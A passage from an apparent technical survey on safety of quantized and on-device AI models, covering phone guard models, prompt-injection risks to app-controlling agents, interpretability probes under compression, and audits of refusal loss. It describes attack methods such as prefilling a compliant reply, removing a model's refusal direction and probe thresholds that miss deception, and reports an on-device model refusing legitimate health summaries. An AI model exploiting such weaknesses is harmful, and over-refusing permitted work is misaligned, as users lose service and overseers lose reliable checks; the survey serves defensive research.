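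LiteLMGuard is a text classifier that checks only prompts. Nakka and colleagues ran it alongside seven small chat models on three phones, where it prevented at least 87% of unsafe replies on average. But the phone tests contained only harmful prompts, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. On a separate set that included harmless questions, it wrongly blocked 2.9% of the harmless ones. At that rate, someone who asks 50 harmless questions a day would have one or two blocked.

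MobileGrail protects an agent that taps and types in phone apps on the user's behalf. Text on a web page might trick the agent into sending money to a stranger. Before each action, MobileGrail compares the action with the screen and with what the user authorised. The phone has room for only three earlier screens, so MobileGrail also keeps a short written record of the user's permissions, suspicious instructions and completed steps. Without this record, it missed 25.5% of violations, up from 13.4%.

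In a live test with 110 tasks, MobileGrail cut fully successful attacks from 13 to 3, and the agent completed 58 tasks instead of 48. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18 because attacks that the guard interrupts count as partly successful. This test used a version with further training, not the 4-bit build measured on the phone. A 4.7-second wait before every tap is also long for a task with many steps.

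A guard with good average scores may not suit a particular app. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested six published guards, including the uncompressed Llama Guard 3-1B, on three sets of prompts and found them unreliable across tasks without further training. One response is to use guards of two sizes, as in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which offers a 0.8-billion-parameter guard for edge devices and a 4-billion-parameter one for ambiguous or adversarial prompts.

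### What compression does to the guard

Zhang and colleagues measured how quantization affects a guard. They tested two versions of MobileGrail, one that writes a long explanation before its verdict and one that writes a short explanation first.

| | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long explanation: violations missed | 19.0% | 18.3% | 22.1% |
| Long explanation: harmless tasks blocked | 14.3% | 11.0% | 10.5% |
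| Short explanation: violations missed | 17.9% | 18.3% | 19.0% |
| Short explanation: harmless tasks blocked | 18.1% | 14.8% | 14.3% |

Both 4-bit guards blocked less. The one with long explanations missed nine more of 290 violations and wrongly stopped eight fewer of 210 harmless tasks, which looks more like a shift towards leniency than a general loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that quantization lowered their main measure by at most 1.4 points, but that measure counts only violations that the guard both blocked and labelled unsafe, so it does not reflect most of the shift. The differences are small, and the 16-bit guard ran on a workstation with different software, so quantization may not be the only cause.

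Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 was compressed much more heavily. Fedorov and colleagues started from a 2.8 GB model and removed four of its 16 layers and some units from the remaining layers. They quantized the weights to 4 bits, mostly during training, and cut the output vocabulary from about 128,000 tokens to the 20 used in its verdicts. Distillation from an 8-billion-parameter teacher raised the guard's F1 by 1.3 points.

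In English, the compressed guard did slightly better than the uncompressed 1B guard, with an F1 of 90.4% against 89.9%. But in French the F1 fell from 93.9% to 87.3%, and in German the share of harmless texts flagged rose from 6.0% to 13.5%. Across the eight languages other than English, the compressed guard had a higher F1 in only three and fewer false alarms in none, although Fedorov and colleagues write that it improved on both measures in five. The researchers changed several things at once, so quantization alone may not have caused the losses.

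A developer therefore needs to test the compressed guard on harmful and harmless text in every language the app supports. Borderline cases deserve the most attention because rounding mostly changes answers near the decision boundary, as *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) also found for image classifiers. For a guard, such cases might be harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

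### What Google and Apple document

Google runs its phone model, Gemini Nano, inside an Android system service called AICore. Zhang and Couque (2024), in *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano*, describe three layers of protection. Google trains the model for safety, includes safety data when it adapts the model to a particular app, and filters the prompt and the result before the app receives the result. Zhang and Couque give no error rates for the filters. Google's *Gemini Nano* page for developers still lists safety filters among AICore's built-in features.

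Apple's on-device model comes with "guardrails", which Apple defines as controls that flag sensitive content in the model's input and output. The model can also refuse requests itself. In *Foundation Models*, a post on Apple's developer forum, the maker of a health app reports that the model in a test version of iOS 27 refused every request to summarise users' glucose and menstrual-cycle data, even though the guardrails had let the prompts through.

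Other developers complain about the guardrails themselves. *Improved Guardrails Error Handling* describes an app that tries to recognise users in deep distress and show them sources of help, and reports that the guardrails often block this check. *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?* reports that requests which used to work began to fail around the release of iOS 26.5. Apple offers a more permissive setting, but an Apple employee warns in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* that the model may still refuse, and asks for examples of false alarms. These individual reports can't show how common the problem is, but they suggest that a system update can change how a finished app behaves, so its developer has to test it again.

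### Local and hosted filtering

When a company hosts a model, one change to its filter protects every user starting with their next request. The company can also run a classifier too large for a phone and look for patterns across conversations and accounts, such as one person trying a hundred versions of a forbidden question. A filter on the device usually has access only to the current conversation.

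Local filters can improve too, but each device has to download the new version. Google states that AICore keeps Gemini Nano up to date. An independent developer may have no such update system. Zhou and colleagues point out that running models locally shifts responsibility for safety from the model's provider to the developer who deploys it. Nakka and colleagues acknowledge that LiteLMGuard does not keep learning and may misjudge prompts unlike those in its training data.

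Local filtering helps protect users' privacy, because a hosted guard for a phone agent would receive every screen, including payments, private messages and medical records. AICore also protects privacy by keeping no record of prompts or results and having no direct internet access, according to Zhang and Couque. Without that record, however, AICore cannot search past requests for repeated attempts at misuse. Local features also work offline and, according to Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*, cost nothing extra per request. Local filtering is not necessarily slower. MobileGrail took 4.7 seconds, while Gemini 3.8 Flash took 5.1, including the network delay.

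A device could also run the filter locally and send only uncertain cases to a server. In *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026), sending the least certain quarter of inputs to the full-precision model recovered 85 to 93% of the accuracy that general classifiers had lost to quantization. For a content filter, however, the cases sent to the server may include the most personal prompts.

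Users can remove a filter that runs on their own device, but not one that runs on the provider's computers. A local filter is therefore weak protection against a user who wants harmful answers. This limits LiteLMGuard, because its threat model includes users who download an unsafe model and gradually start to seek harmful information from it. Such users could run the model without the filter. Local filters are better suited to protecting users from harm they don't want, such as an unexpected harmful reply or a web page that tricks their agent into making a payment.

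## Explanations and internal readouts of compressed models

A guard model judges text, but a developer may also want an explanation of which part of an input led to an answer, or an internal readout that checks a model's activations for signs of danger before it replies. If the model is compressed, the developer has to find out whether these tools can run on the device and whether findings from the original model still hold for the compressed one.

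### What each method needs

Grad-CAM draws a heatmap of the image regions that supported an answer. It uses the last convolutional layer, which outputs a stack of feature maps, each showing where a learned pattern appears in the image. For each map $A_k$, Grad-CAM computes how much the answer's score $y$ would rise if the map's values rose slightly, averaged over its $N$ positions. It then adds up the maps with these weights and sets negative values to zero:

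$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{k,i}}, \qquad M_i = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A_{k,i}\Big)$$

If two maps have weights of 2 and −1, a position where their values are 3 and 1 gets a heat of 5. A position where their values are 1 and 4 gets −2, which is set to 0.

The weights are gradients, which many edge accelerators can't compute. For some networks, developers can calculate them in advance. ResNet18, for example, averages its last feature maps and passes the averages to a single linear layer, so the gradients are constants. The device then only has to read the feature maps.

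LIME makes many altered copies of an image, usually by hiding random patches, and runs the network on each. It then fits a simple linear model that predicts the network's score from which patches were visible, giving more weight to copies close to the original image. The coefficients show how much each patch mattered. LIME needs no gradients, so it works on any accelerator, but it is slow. With 1,000 copies and 22 ms per pass, one explanation takes 22 seconds.

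A linear probe is a small classifier that reads one layer's activations $h$. It computes a weighted sum and turns it into a probability, for instance that a statement is false:

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b)$$

*Grounding Probes* (2026) reports that this takes less than 0.5 ms, and that nearly all the time goes into the forward pass that produces the activations. A probe on the chat model itself uses a forward pass that the device runs anyway. *Grounding Probes* instead uses a separate observer model to read the text, which takes up memory and time as a guard model does.

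A sparse autoencoder splits a layer's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature represents a concept people can recognize, such as a mention of weapons. A published autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B has 16,384 features for a layer with 2,304 activations. Reading the features therefore takes about 38 million extra weights, or 75 MB at 16 bits, which fits on a phone but not on a microcontroller.

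Training an autoencoder requires data-centre hardware. *How Small Can We Go?* (Yeung, 2026) reports that Google's Gemma Scope project trained each of its autoencoders on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Storing the activations of the Gemma layer described above for 4 billion tokens, as 32-bit numbers, would take about 37 TB.

Probes and autoencoders also need a layer that the compiler has not merged with its neighbours.

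### Heatmaps before and after quantization

Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, compared heatmaps from five image networks with those from 8-bit and 4-bit versions of the same networks. They rounded only the weights, choosing values that kept each layer's output close to the original. The two tasks were telling pizza from steak (1,250 images) and telling apart two kinds of two-wheeler (1,000 images). Accuracy fell only slightly.

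The table gives the average correlation between the heatmaps from the original model and the build for the same image. A value of 1 means the same pattern, and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Network | Grad-CAM, 8 bits | Grad-CAM, 4 bits | LIME, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.958 | 0.963 | 0.831 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.715 | 0.825 | 0.556 |
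| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.748 | 0.384 | 0.284 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.593 | 0.228 | 0.109 |

The maps changed most in MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0, the two networks designed to be small and efficient and the ones a developer would most likely put on an edge device. Rabbi and colleagues also compared the most important fifth of the image before and after quantization, measuring overlap as the shared area divided by the combined area. For EfficientNet-B0's LIME maps at 8 bits, the overlap was 0.143, compared with about 0.11 for two random fifths of an image.

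DenseNet161 may be stable simply because the method rounded only part of the network coarsely. Its 8-bit and 4-bit LIME maps correlate with each other at 0.994, more closely than either does with the original's maps. If rounding caused the differences from the original, the 4-bit maps should be further from it than the 8-bit maps.

The low LIME values are also hard to interpret without a baseline. LIME hides patches at random, so two runs on the same network can produce different maps. Rabbi and colleagues do not report how well repeated runs on the original network agree. If those runs correlate at only 0.4 for MobileNetV2, its value of 0.384 shows almost no effect of quantization. EfficientNet-B0 also ranks last under Grad-CAM, which has no such randomness, so its maps probably did change.

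A separate test checked whether the maps identify the regions that drive the prediction. It removes the regions marked as important, most important first, and records how fast confidence falls. Then it adds them back to a blurred image and records how fast confidence rises. A larger gap between the two curves indicates a better map. For EfficientNet-B0 at 8 bits, the gap grew from 0.243 to 0.309 with Grad-CAM and from 0.156 to 0.179 with LIME. The largest loss was in VGG19's LIME maps at 4 bits, where the gap fell from 0.425 to 0.336. Most maps computed on the quantized networks therefore described them about as well as the earlier maps described the originals. A developer can still explain a quantized network, but has to compute the explanation on that network, not on the original.

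Rabbi and colleagues looked separately at images that the original model classified correctly and the compressed build misclassified. The two models' Grad-CAM maps for these images were negatively correlated on average, and they conclude that the build relied on different evidence. But the maps may also differ because, with only two classes, the models chose opposite ones. If each map shows support for the class its own model chose, one highlights what looks like pizza and the other what looks like steak, and these maps would differ even within a single network.

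Another weakness of two-class tasks is that a network can switch between cues without losing accuracy, since it can tell pizza from steak by the crust, the topping or the plate. With hundreds of similar classes, a network may have less freedom to switch, or switching may be more likely to cause errors.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

Duan, whose perplexity measurements showed how rounding affects Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M, mainly wanted to know whether autoencoder features survive it. The experiment ran the original and each rounded version on the same text, 500,000 tokens for Gemma, and passed both sets of activations through the same published autoencoder. For each feature $j$, with strength $x_t$ in the original and $y_t$ in the rounded model at token $t$, Duan computed the correlation

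$$c_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{x_t-m_x}{s_x}\cdot\frac{y_t-m_y}{s_y}$$

Here $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of each strength over the $N$ tokens. A feature was classed as surviving if $c_j$ was above 0.9, degraded if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it was below 0.5. Only features active on more than 0.1% of tokens in the original model were included. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B.

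| Bits | Change in perplexity | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

At 7 bits, perplexity improved even though almost a fifth of the features had degraded. When Duan measured perplexity again with longer passages, it also improved by 3.5% at 6 bits, where only half of the features survived. A developer who chose a precision by perplexity alone would have missed this damage to the features. However, the original model's perplexity was 459 in the main test and 46 with longer passages. Both are high for a model of this size, so the test set-up may not have suited the model, and the small improvements mean little.

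The percentages also depend on the threshold. For Pythia-70M at 6 bits, 80% of features survived at a threshold of 0.8, 62% at 0.9 and 44% at 0.95. Correlation does not measure scale. If rounding halved a feature's strength on every token, $c_j$ would still be 1, but a monitor that raises an alarm above a fixed strength would miss many cases.

Weak features were the most fragile. In Gemma at 6 bits, 92% of the top quarter of features by peak survived, compared with 5% of the bottom quarter. Rare features were no more fragile than common ones once Duan controlled for strength. A developer who relies on a particular feature can therefore get a fair idea of whether it will survive from its peak in the original model.

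Duan used plain rounding, which is cruder than the methods used for most published compressed models. It changed Gemma's weights by 21% on average at 4 bits, compared with 5% at 6 bits. A better method makes smaller errors, so more than 12.4% of the features would probably survive at 4 bits, though this experiment doesn't show exactly how many.

Singh and Sajjad (2025) reported more reassuring results in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*. They examined individual neurons in several language models at 8 and 4 bits and found no drastic change. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, 23.4% of neurons were "dead" (inactive on all the test data) at both 16 and 4 bits. The number of neurons that contributed strongly to predictions changed more, falling from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B at 4 bits and rising from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2. However, these counts can stay the same even if different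 neurons make them up. Duan's test was stricter because it compared each feature with itself, so the two results do not contradict each other.

### Probes and steering directions

A probe depends on a single direction in the activations, and such directions seem to survive quantization much better than most autoencoder features did in Duan's test. At each precision, *Steering Under Compression* (2026) separately extracted steering directions, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. At 8 bits, their cosine similarity to the original model's directions was 0.989 to 0.998, an angle of at most about 9 degrees. In NF4, a common 4-bit format with unevenly spaced values, it was 0.945 to 0.990, or at most about 19 degrees. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be nearly at right angles.

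*One Vector or Many?* (2026) tested whether a steering method fitted on the original model to reduce toxic text still works after quantization. Steering removed 88 to 92% of the toxicity from the 4-bit model, whether the method was fitted on the original or refitted on the 4-bit model. At 8 bits, quantization changed the average push on the activations by only 2 to 3%, no more than refitting the method on the original model did. At 4 bits, the change was two to four times as large as the change from refitting, but it hardly affected how much toxicity steering removed.

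Steering tolerates small errors in direction, but a probe must classify each text. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) counted how many classifications changed when 768 probes were moved between number formats and batch sizes. On identical prompts, only 0.076% changed, and accuracy never shifted by more than half a percentage point. But the formats were 32-bit or 16-bit and the probes detected sentiment and spam, so the result is weak evidence about how a danger probe would perform on a 4-bit build.

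*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) trained probes on 4-bit builds of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that true and made-up answers were linearly separable in the middle and later layers. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) found that builds made with practical methods, including GPTQ and AWQ, kept internal representations of the truth even when a deceptive prompt led them to give false answers. Both results suggest that a developer can train a useful probe on a 4-bit build, but they don't show that a probe trained on the original model would keep its error rate on the build.

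The alarm threshold is the most likely thing to go wrong. Suppose a probe's scores on harmless texts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the developer sets the threshold for 2% false alarms. If quantization raises all scores by 0.3, false alarms double to 4%. The AUROC stays the same because harmful texts still score higher than harmless ones as often as before. A developer who checks only the AUROC will therefore miss the change.

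Detection can depend just as strongly on the threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsified results in AI agents' work. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it detected 57% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate and only 19% at 1%. Developers should therefore recalibrate the threshold for each build on texts from normal use.

### Internal recognition of danger

Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, measured whether quantization changes how clearly a chat model's activations distinguish harmful from harmless requests. Their method reads the model's state just before it writes the first token of its reply:

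1. On 100 ordinary texts, it estimates how a small change in each layer's activations carries through to the final layer. This step needs gradients.
2. It uses these estimates to translate each layer's activations into the 100 vocabulary tokens that the layer most strongly prepares the model to use later.
3. It counts how many of these tokens are on a fixed list of safety words, such as "illegal" and "dangerous", and adds up the counts over all layers.
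4. It calculates the AUROC for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones by this count.

The test used 313 harmful prompts and 320 harmless ones with alarming wording, so a model could not score well just by reacting to words like "kill". The table compares this recognition score with how often an automatic grader judged replies to the harmful prompts to be harmful.

| Model | Recognition, 16 bits | Recognition, 8 bits | Recognition, 4 bits | Harmful replies, 16 bits | Harmful replies, 4 bits |
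|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 0.976 | 0.975 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 0.980 | 0.973 | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.969 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, extra safety training | 0.976 | 0.977 | 0.979 | 34.5% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 0.896 | 0.854 | 20.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, refusal removed | 0.593 | 0.604 | 0.679 | 90.4% | 87.5% |

Recognition hardly changed in any model at 8 bits, and at 4 bits it fell clearly only in Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest. This fits the general finding that rounding harms small models more.

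Prosvirnin and colleagues propose the method as an early warning that could reveal damage before harmful replies increase, but their data do not yet support this. Qwen3-1.7B lost the most recognition, but its 4-bit build gave slightly fewer harmful replies than the original. The researchers also counted words that suggest willingness to help, such as "sure" and "step". At 4 bits, the balance of these words shifted towards harmful prompts in the three ordinary Qwen models, which they call the main vulnerability of quantized models. Yet no model gave more harmful replies at 4 bits. The researchers acknowledge that polite refusals also contain many of these words, so the shift may partly reflect a change in style.

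The last row of the table is for a version of Qwen3-4B edited to remove its refusal direction, the direction in the activations on which refusals largely depend. Its score rose after 4-bit rounding because the average number of safety words fell more on harmless prompts (from 19.1 to 13.5) than on harmful ones (from 18.5 to 15.2). Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest that the rounding erases part of the edit and so restores the lost recognition. This explanation needs care, because the number fell even on harmful prompts and the 4-bit build still refused none of the harmful requests.

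Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, used a simpler measure, the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it fell from 5.67 standard deviations at 16 bits to 5.42 at 4 bits. With only 16 pairs of prompts, a difference this small could be due to chance. The distance was still 5.45 standard deviations in a modified Llama model that complied with nearly all harmful requests. Since a large distance does not prove that a model behaves safely, developers also have to test its replies.

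### A changed model or a mismatched tool?

A readout can change because the model works differently or because the tool no longer fits. Duan's autoencoder had learned the directions that the original model used. If rounding turns these directions slightly, later layers may still use the information while the autoencoder reads it badly. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can't rely on the original model's autoencoder for a coarsely rounded build. Duan did not test whether the affected features had stopped influencing the model's answers, so we can't conclude that a 6-bit Gemma has lost half of its concepts.

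Studies of pruning suggest that a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model can remain useful on the pruned one. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half of the weights in the main layers of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. The original autoencoders did only slightly worse on the pruned models than newly trained ones. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), the share of variance that Gemma 3 1B's autoencoder failed to reconstruct rose only from 1.1% to 2.4% after careful pruning of half the weights. Removing the smallest weights instead raised it to 7.7% and cut the number of active features per token from 11.4 to 4.5.

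However, these studies mostly measured how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations, and reconstruction quality can stay almost constant while the features change. Yeung stored GPT-2's activations at various precisions and trained a new autoencoder on each version. Between the mildest compression and a much stronger one, the reconstruction error rose only from 13.55% to 13.61%, but the share of the original autoencoder's features that reappeared in the new one fell from 61% to 38%.

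Refitting the tool on the build removes the mismatch, but autoencoder training is unstable. When Yeung retrained on identical data with a different random seed, only 23% of the features reappeared. Even changing one in a million stored values by the smallest possible amount left only 70.5%. If a developer trained one autoencoder on the original and another on the build, most features would differ even if quantization had no effect. To measure the effect of quantization, the developer also has to train a second autoencoder on the original with a new seed and use the difference between the original's two autoencoders as the baseline. That baseline depends on the amount of training, since agreement between seeds rose to 42% with ten times as much. A person or program must then label the new features.

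Probes are much easier to refit, since they need only labelled examples and a short calculation, and the result is easier to interpret. If the old probe fails on the build but a new one works, the information is still there and the old probe was mismatched. If the new one fails too, the information is gone or no longer encoded linearly. A working probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. To test that, a researcher has to change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model's answer changes. The toxicity experiment did something similar, and its success at 4 bits is good evidence that the relevant directions kept their effect on the model's output.

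The mismatch objection applies less to the other two studies. Grad-CAM and LIME compute each map anew from the network being explained, and Prosvirnin and colleagues re-estimated their translation at each precision. The readouts in these studies can still be noisy, but not because a tool was fitted to the wrong model.

### Analysing an identical copy offline

A developer who doesn't need the explanation immediately can produce it elsewhere. The device records its inputs, and a workstation later replays them through an identical copy of the build. The workstation can compute gradients, run LIME thousands of times and store every layer's activations without a deadline or slowing the device. *AgentDecept* used this approach, replaying records of agents' work through a language model and applying its probes to the resulting activations.

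Any copy used for analysis must be a copy of the compressed build that is deployed, not of the original model. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) studied a preference that a model had picked up from training data that never openly mentioned it. Rounding to 8 bits left the preference unchanged, but rounding to 4 bits shifted it while the model remained fluent. An analysis of the original or an 8-bit copy would therefore have misrepresented the 4-bit build.

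Making a workstation copy of the device's model is straightforward when only the weights are quantized. The workstation reverses the scaling and gets the same weights that the device uses, in a format that supports gradients. If the device also rounds activations or calculates in integers, the workstation must simulate those steps. The developer can check the copy by comparing its outputs with those the device recorded.

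For a language model, the workstation should replay the recorded reply instead of generating a new one. Khatri found that changing only the batch size in a 16-bit format changed the generated text by the 20th token in a quarter of cases. The probes' verdicts changed 12.9% of the time where the text differed, compared with 0.12 to 0.15% where it stayed the same.

Recording the text of a 32,000-token conversation takes only 128 kB at four bytes per token, whereas recording one layer's activations for Llama 3.1 8B would take about 262 MB at 16 bits per value. Camera images take up far more space than text, so a vehicle might keep only the last minute of images and save them when a monitor raises an alarm.

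Offline analysis can explain a crash or a harmful reply and help prevent the next one, but it cannot stop the first. It also requires a record of what the user wrote or what the camera saw, which conflicts with privacy, often a reason for running a model locally. Google's AICore keeps no such record, so app developers have nothing to replay unless a user chooses to send a report. For checks that must act immediately, a probe trained on the build is the most practical of these tools on a phone or robot, provided the compiler leaves the layer it reads accessible.

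## Whether quantized chat models refuse less or show more bias

Developers often test a chat model's safety at full precision and then ship a quantized build. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, explains that the build inherits the original's test results and that people rarely check it again. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The original passed its safety tests.
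2. The build does about as well as the original on tests of quality.
3. Builds that keep their quality also keep their safety.
4. So the build is safe.

The link between quality and safety is the easiest part to test, because one build that keeps its quality but refuses far fewer harmful requests is enough to disprove it as a general rule.

### Builds that keep their quality but refuse less

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) looked for such builds among six open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, comparing 45 quantized builds with six baselines. Of the quantized builds, 34 are GGUF files at precisions from 8 bits down to about 2, five use 4-bit AWQ, and six use 4-bit GPTQ.

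Each build answered 735 ordinary prompts and 468 safety prompts. The safety prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's refusal), questions that invite popular falsehoods and multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. Kadadekar scored quality by how coherent the replies were and how closely they matched reference answers. The most concerning builds were those whose quality fell by at most 2 percentage points while refusal fell by at least 10, because a developer who checked only quality would probably approve them.

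Nine builds met this description. The quality score in the table is BERTScore, which measures how similar a reply is in meaning to a reference answer.

| Model | Build | Change in quality score (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
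| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF, Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

The table includes seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. The two made from Qwen2.5-1.5B declined in both quality and refusal rate, so an ordinary quality test would catch them. Kadadekar rejected nine of the 11 builds, all except the two made from Qwen2.5-7B.

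GGUF builds did much better. Only two of the 34 are in the table, both at less than 4 bits per weight. Q4_K_M is a GGUF format with about 4.85 bits per weight, and refusal rates changed by at most 2.7 points in all six Q4_K_M builds. Kadadekar still rejected one of them after further checks and treats the slightly larger Q5_K_M as a cautious minimum that still needs testing. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 134 v3* recommends a lower minimum for safety, Q4_K_M.

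The smaller drops are less certain. All the refusal changes in the table are multiples of 1/220, so each build was probably tested on 220 prompts. A 12-point drop would then mean 27 fewer refusals, and a 68-point drop would mean 150. Kadadekar measured refusal in two ways, by searching for typical refusal phrases and by having a language model judge each reply. For Mistral-7B's Q4_K_M build, the two rates differed by 65 points. Under the language-model measure, no Q3_K_S build changed by more than 8.2 points, so the 13.6-point drop in the table depends on the choice of measure.

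The evidence for the large losses under AWQ and GPTQ is stronger. The judge model's labels showed changes of up to 57 points with AWQ and 51 with GPTQ. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 replies, and its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9% of them. All nine builds kept their classification.

But quantization may not be the only cause. The AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in different software from the GGUF builds, and the baseline for the two 7-billion-parameter models seems to have been an 8-bit GGUF file. Rounding also can't easily explain why the quality score of Llama 3.2 1B rose by more than 8 points. The prompt format, the length of the replies, or something else may also have changed. A developer who switches software while converting a model would still face the combined effect.

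Kadadekar also checked whether quality and safety rose and fell together as precision changed. For all 36 pairs of a quality measure and a safety measure, the relationship was positive in some of the six models and negative in others. For example, refusal rose with BERTScore in three models and fell in the other three. Unrelated measures would give roughly this result, because six random signs all agree only once in 32 cases. This suggests that quality is a poor guide to safety, not that better quality makes a model less safe.

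### Internal warning signs and the wording of refusals

Four internal measures also did not distinguish dangerous builds from safe ones: the model's uncertainty about its first token, the angle of its refusal direction, its calibration, and the rounding error in neurons that respond strongly to harmful prompts. The refusal direction's cosine similarity to the original model's stayed above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ build, even the one whose refusal rate fell 68 points. Those neurons had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this was true of both safe and dangerous builds.

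Changes in wording were more informative. A model often opens many of its refusals with the same few words. In the dangerous builds, the openings became more varied and the refusals longer. Kadadekar combined four such features into a score:

$$\mathrm{RTSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\phi_i$$

The features are the share of refusals with the most common opening, the number of different openings, how evenly refusals are spread across those openings, and the average refusal length. Each $\phi_i$ is the size of a feature's change from the baseline, scaled to between 0 and 1. The weight $w_i$ is larger for features that correlate more strongly with lost refusals. In the GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B, the share with the most common opening fell by 33.5 points and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens, which contributed to a score of 0.43.

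With a cutoff of 0.10, the score cleared 23 of the 45 builds and flagged the other 22, including all nine dangerous ones, for full safety tests. But Kadadekar chose the features and the cutoff using the same builds, so the score may work less well on other builds. Computing the score also requires the build's replies to harmful prompts, and a developer who has those could count the refusals instead.

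### Audits that found smaller or mixed effects

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, report more reassuring results. They tested nine chat models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that produce a harmful reply, using six judge models to rate about 322,000 replies.

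At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety before quantization. Its attack success rate nearly doubled, from 18.5% to 36.0%. Prasad and Pal conclude that 4-bit and 8-bit quantization can be reasonable for strongly aligned models.

Kadadekar's results make it risky to rely on that rule. Llama 3.2 1B's refusal rate fell 68 points after GPTQ, so the model must have refused at least 68% of the test prompts before. The two studies also disagree about AWQ. In Kadadekar's study, refusal rates fell by about 16 points or more in three of five AWQ builds, while quality held steady. Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies measured safety, since a reply that doesn't refuse isn't always harmful.

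Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, compared 66 quantized builds and found no method that was always the safest. At 2 bits, Mistral lost more safety than Llama, but at 4 bits the AWQ and QuIP# methods reduced Llama's safety more than Mistral's. One 2-bit method, AQLM, kept Llama's safety stable on both test sets, so a build with fewer bits is not always less safe. Builds generally lost more safety on the researchers' own test set, OpenSafetyMini, than on the older XSafety, so an audit's choice of prompts affects how much damage it finds.

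Quantization can also make a model refuse more. Prosvirnin and colleagues cite earlier work in which compression made models refuse less in some cases and more in others.

Some studies suggest that small models are more at risk. *MOMAT* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter and a 13-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations on two sets of harmful prompts. The smaller model's attack success rate rose by 4.4 and 3.0 points, while the larger one's fell by 0.7 and 2.0. The paper calls the smaller model's result a safety collapse, which seems too strong for a change of 3 or 4 points. Two models are also too few to show that size caused the difference.

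*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) gives an example from an even smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The original model refused to help with a phishing message, but the 4-bit build wrote one. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often quantized builds comply with requests that the original refuses.

Park, Kim and Lee tested how firmly quantized models refuse by writing the start of a compliant reply into the model's own turn, so that the model only had to continue it. They did this using the chat format, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. At 2 bits, the failures were concentrated in the smallest models. Kaya (2026), who describes the method in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, points out that forcing the start of a reply is not a realistic attack on a local model, because anyone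 who has the model's file can remove its safety training directly. It is more useful for testing whether a model can still refuse after a bad start.

### Temperature and the key-value cache

Settings outside the model file, such as the sampling temperature, can also change how often a model refuses. As in distillation, a higher temperature flattens the probabilities, so the model picks unlikely tokens more often.

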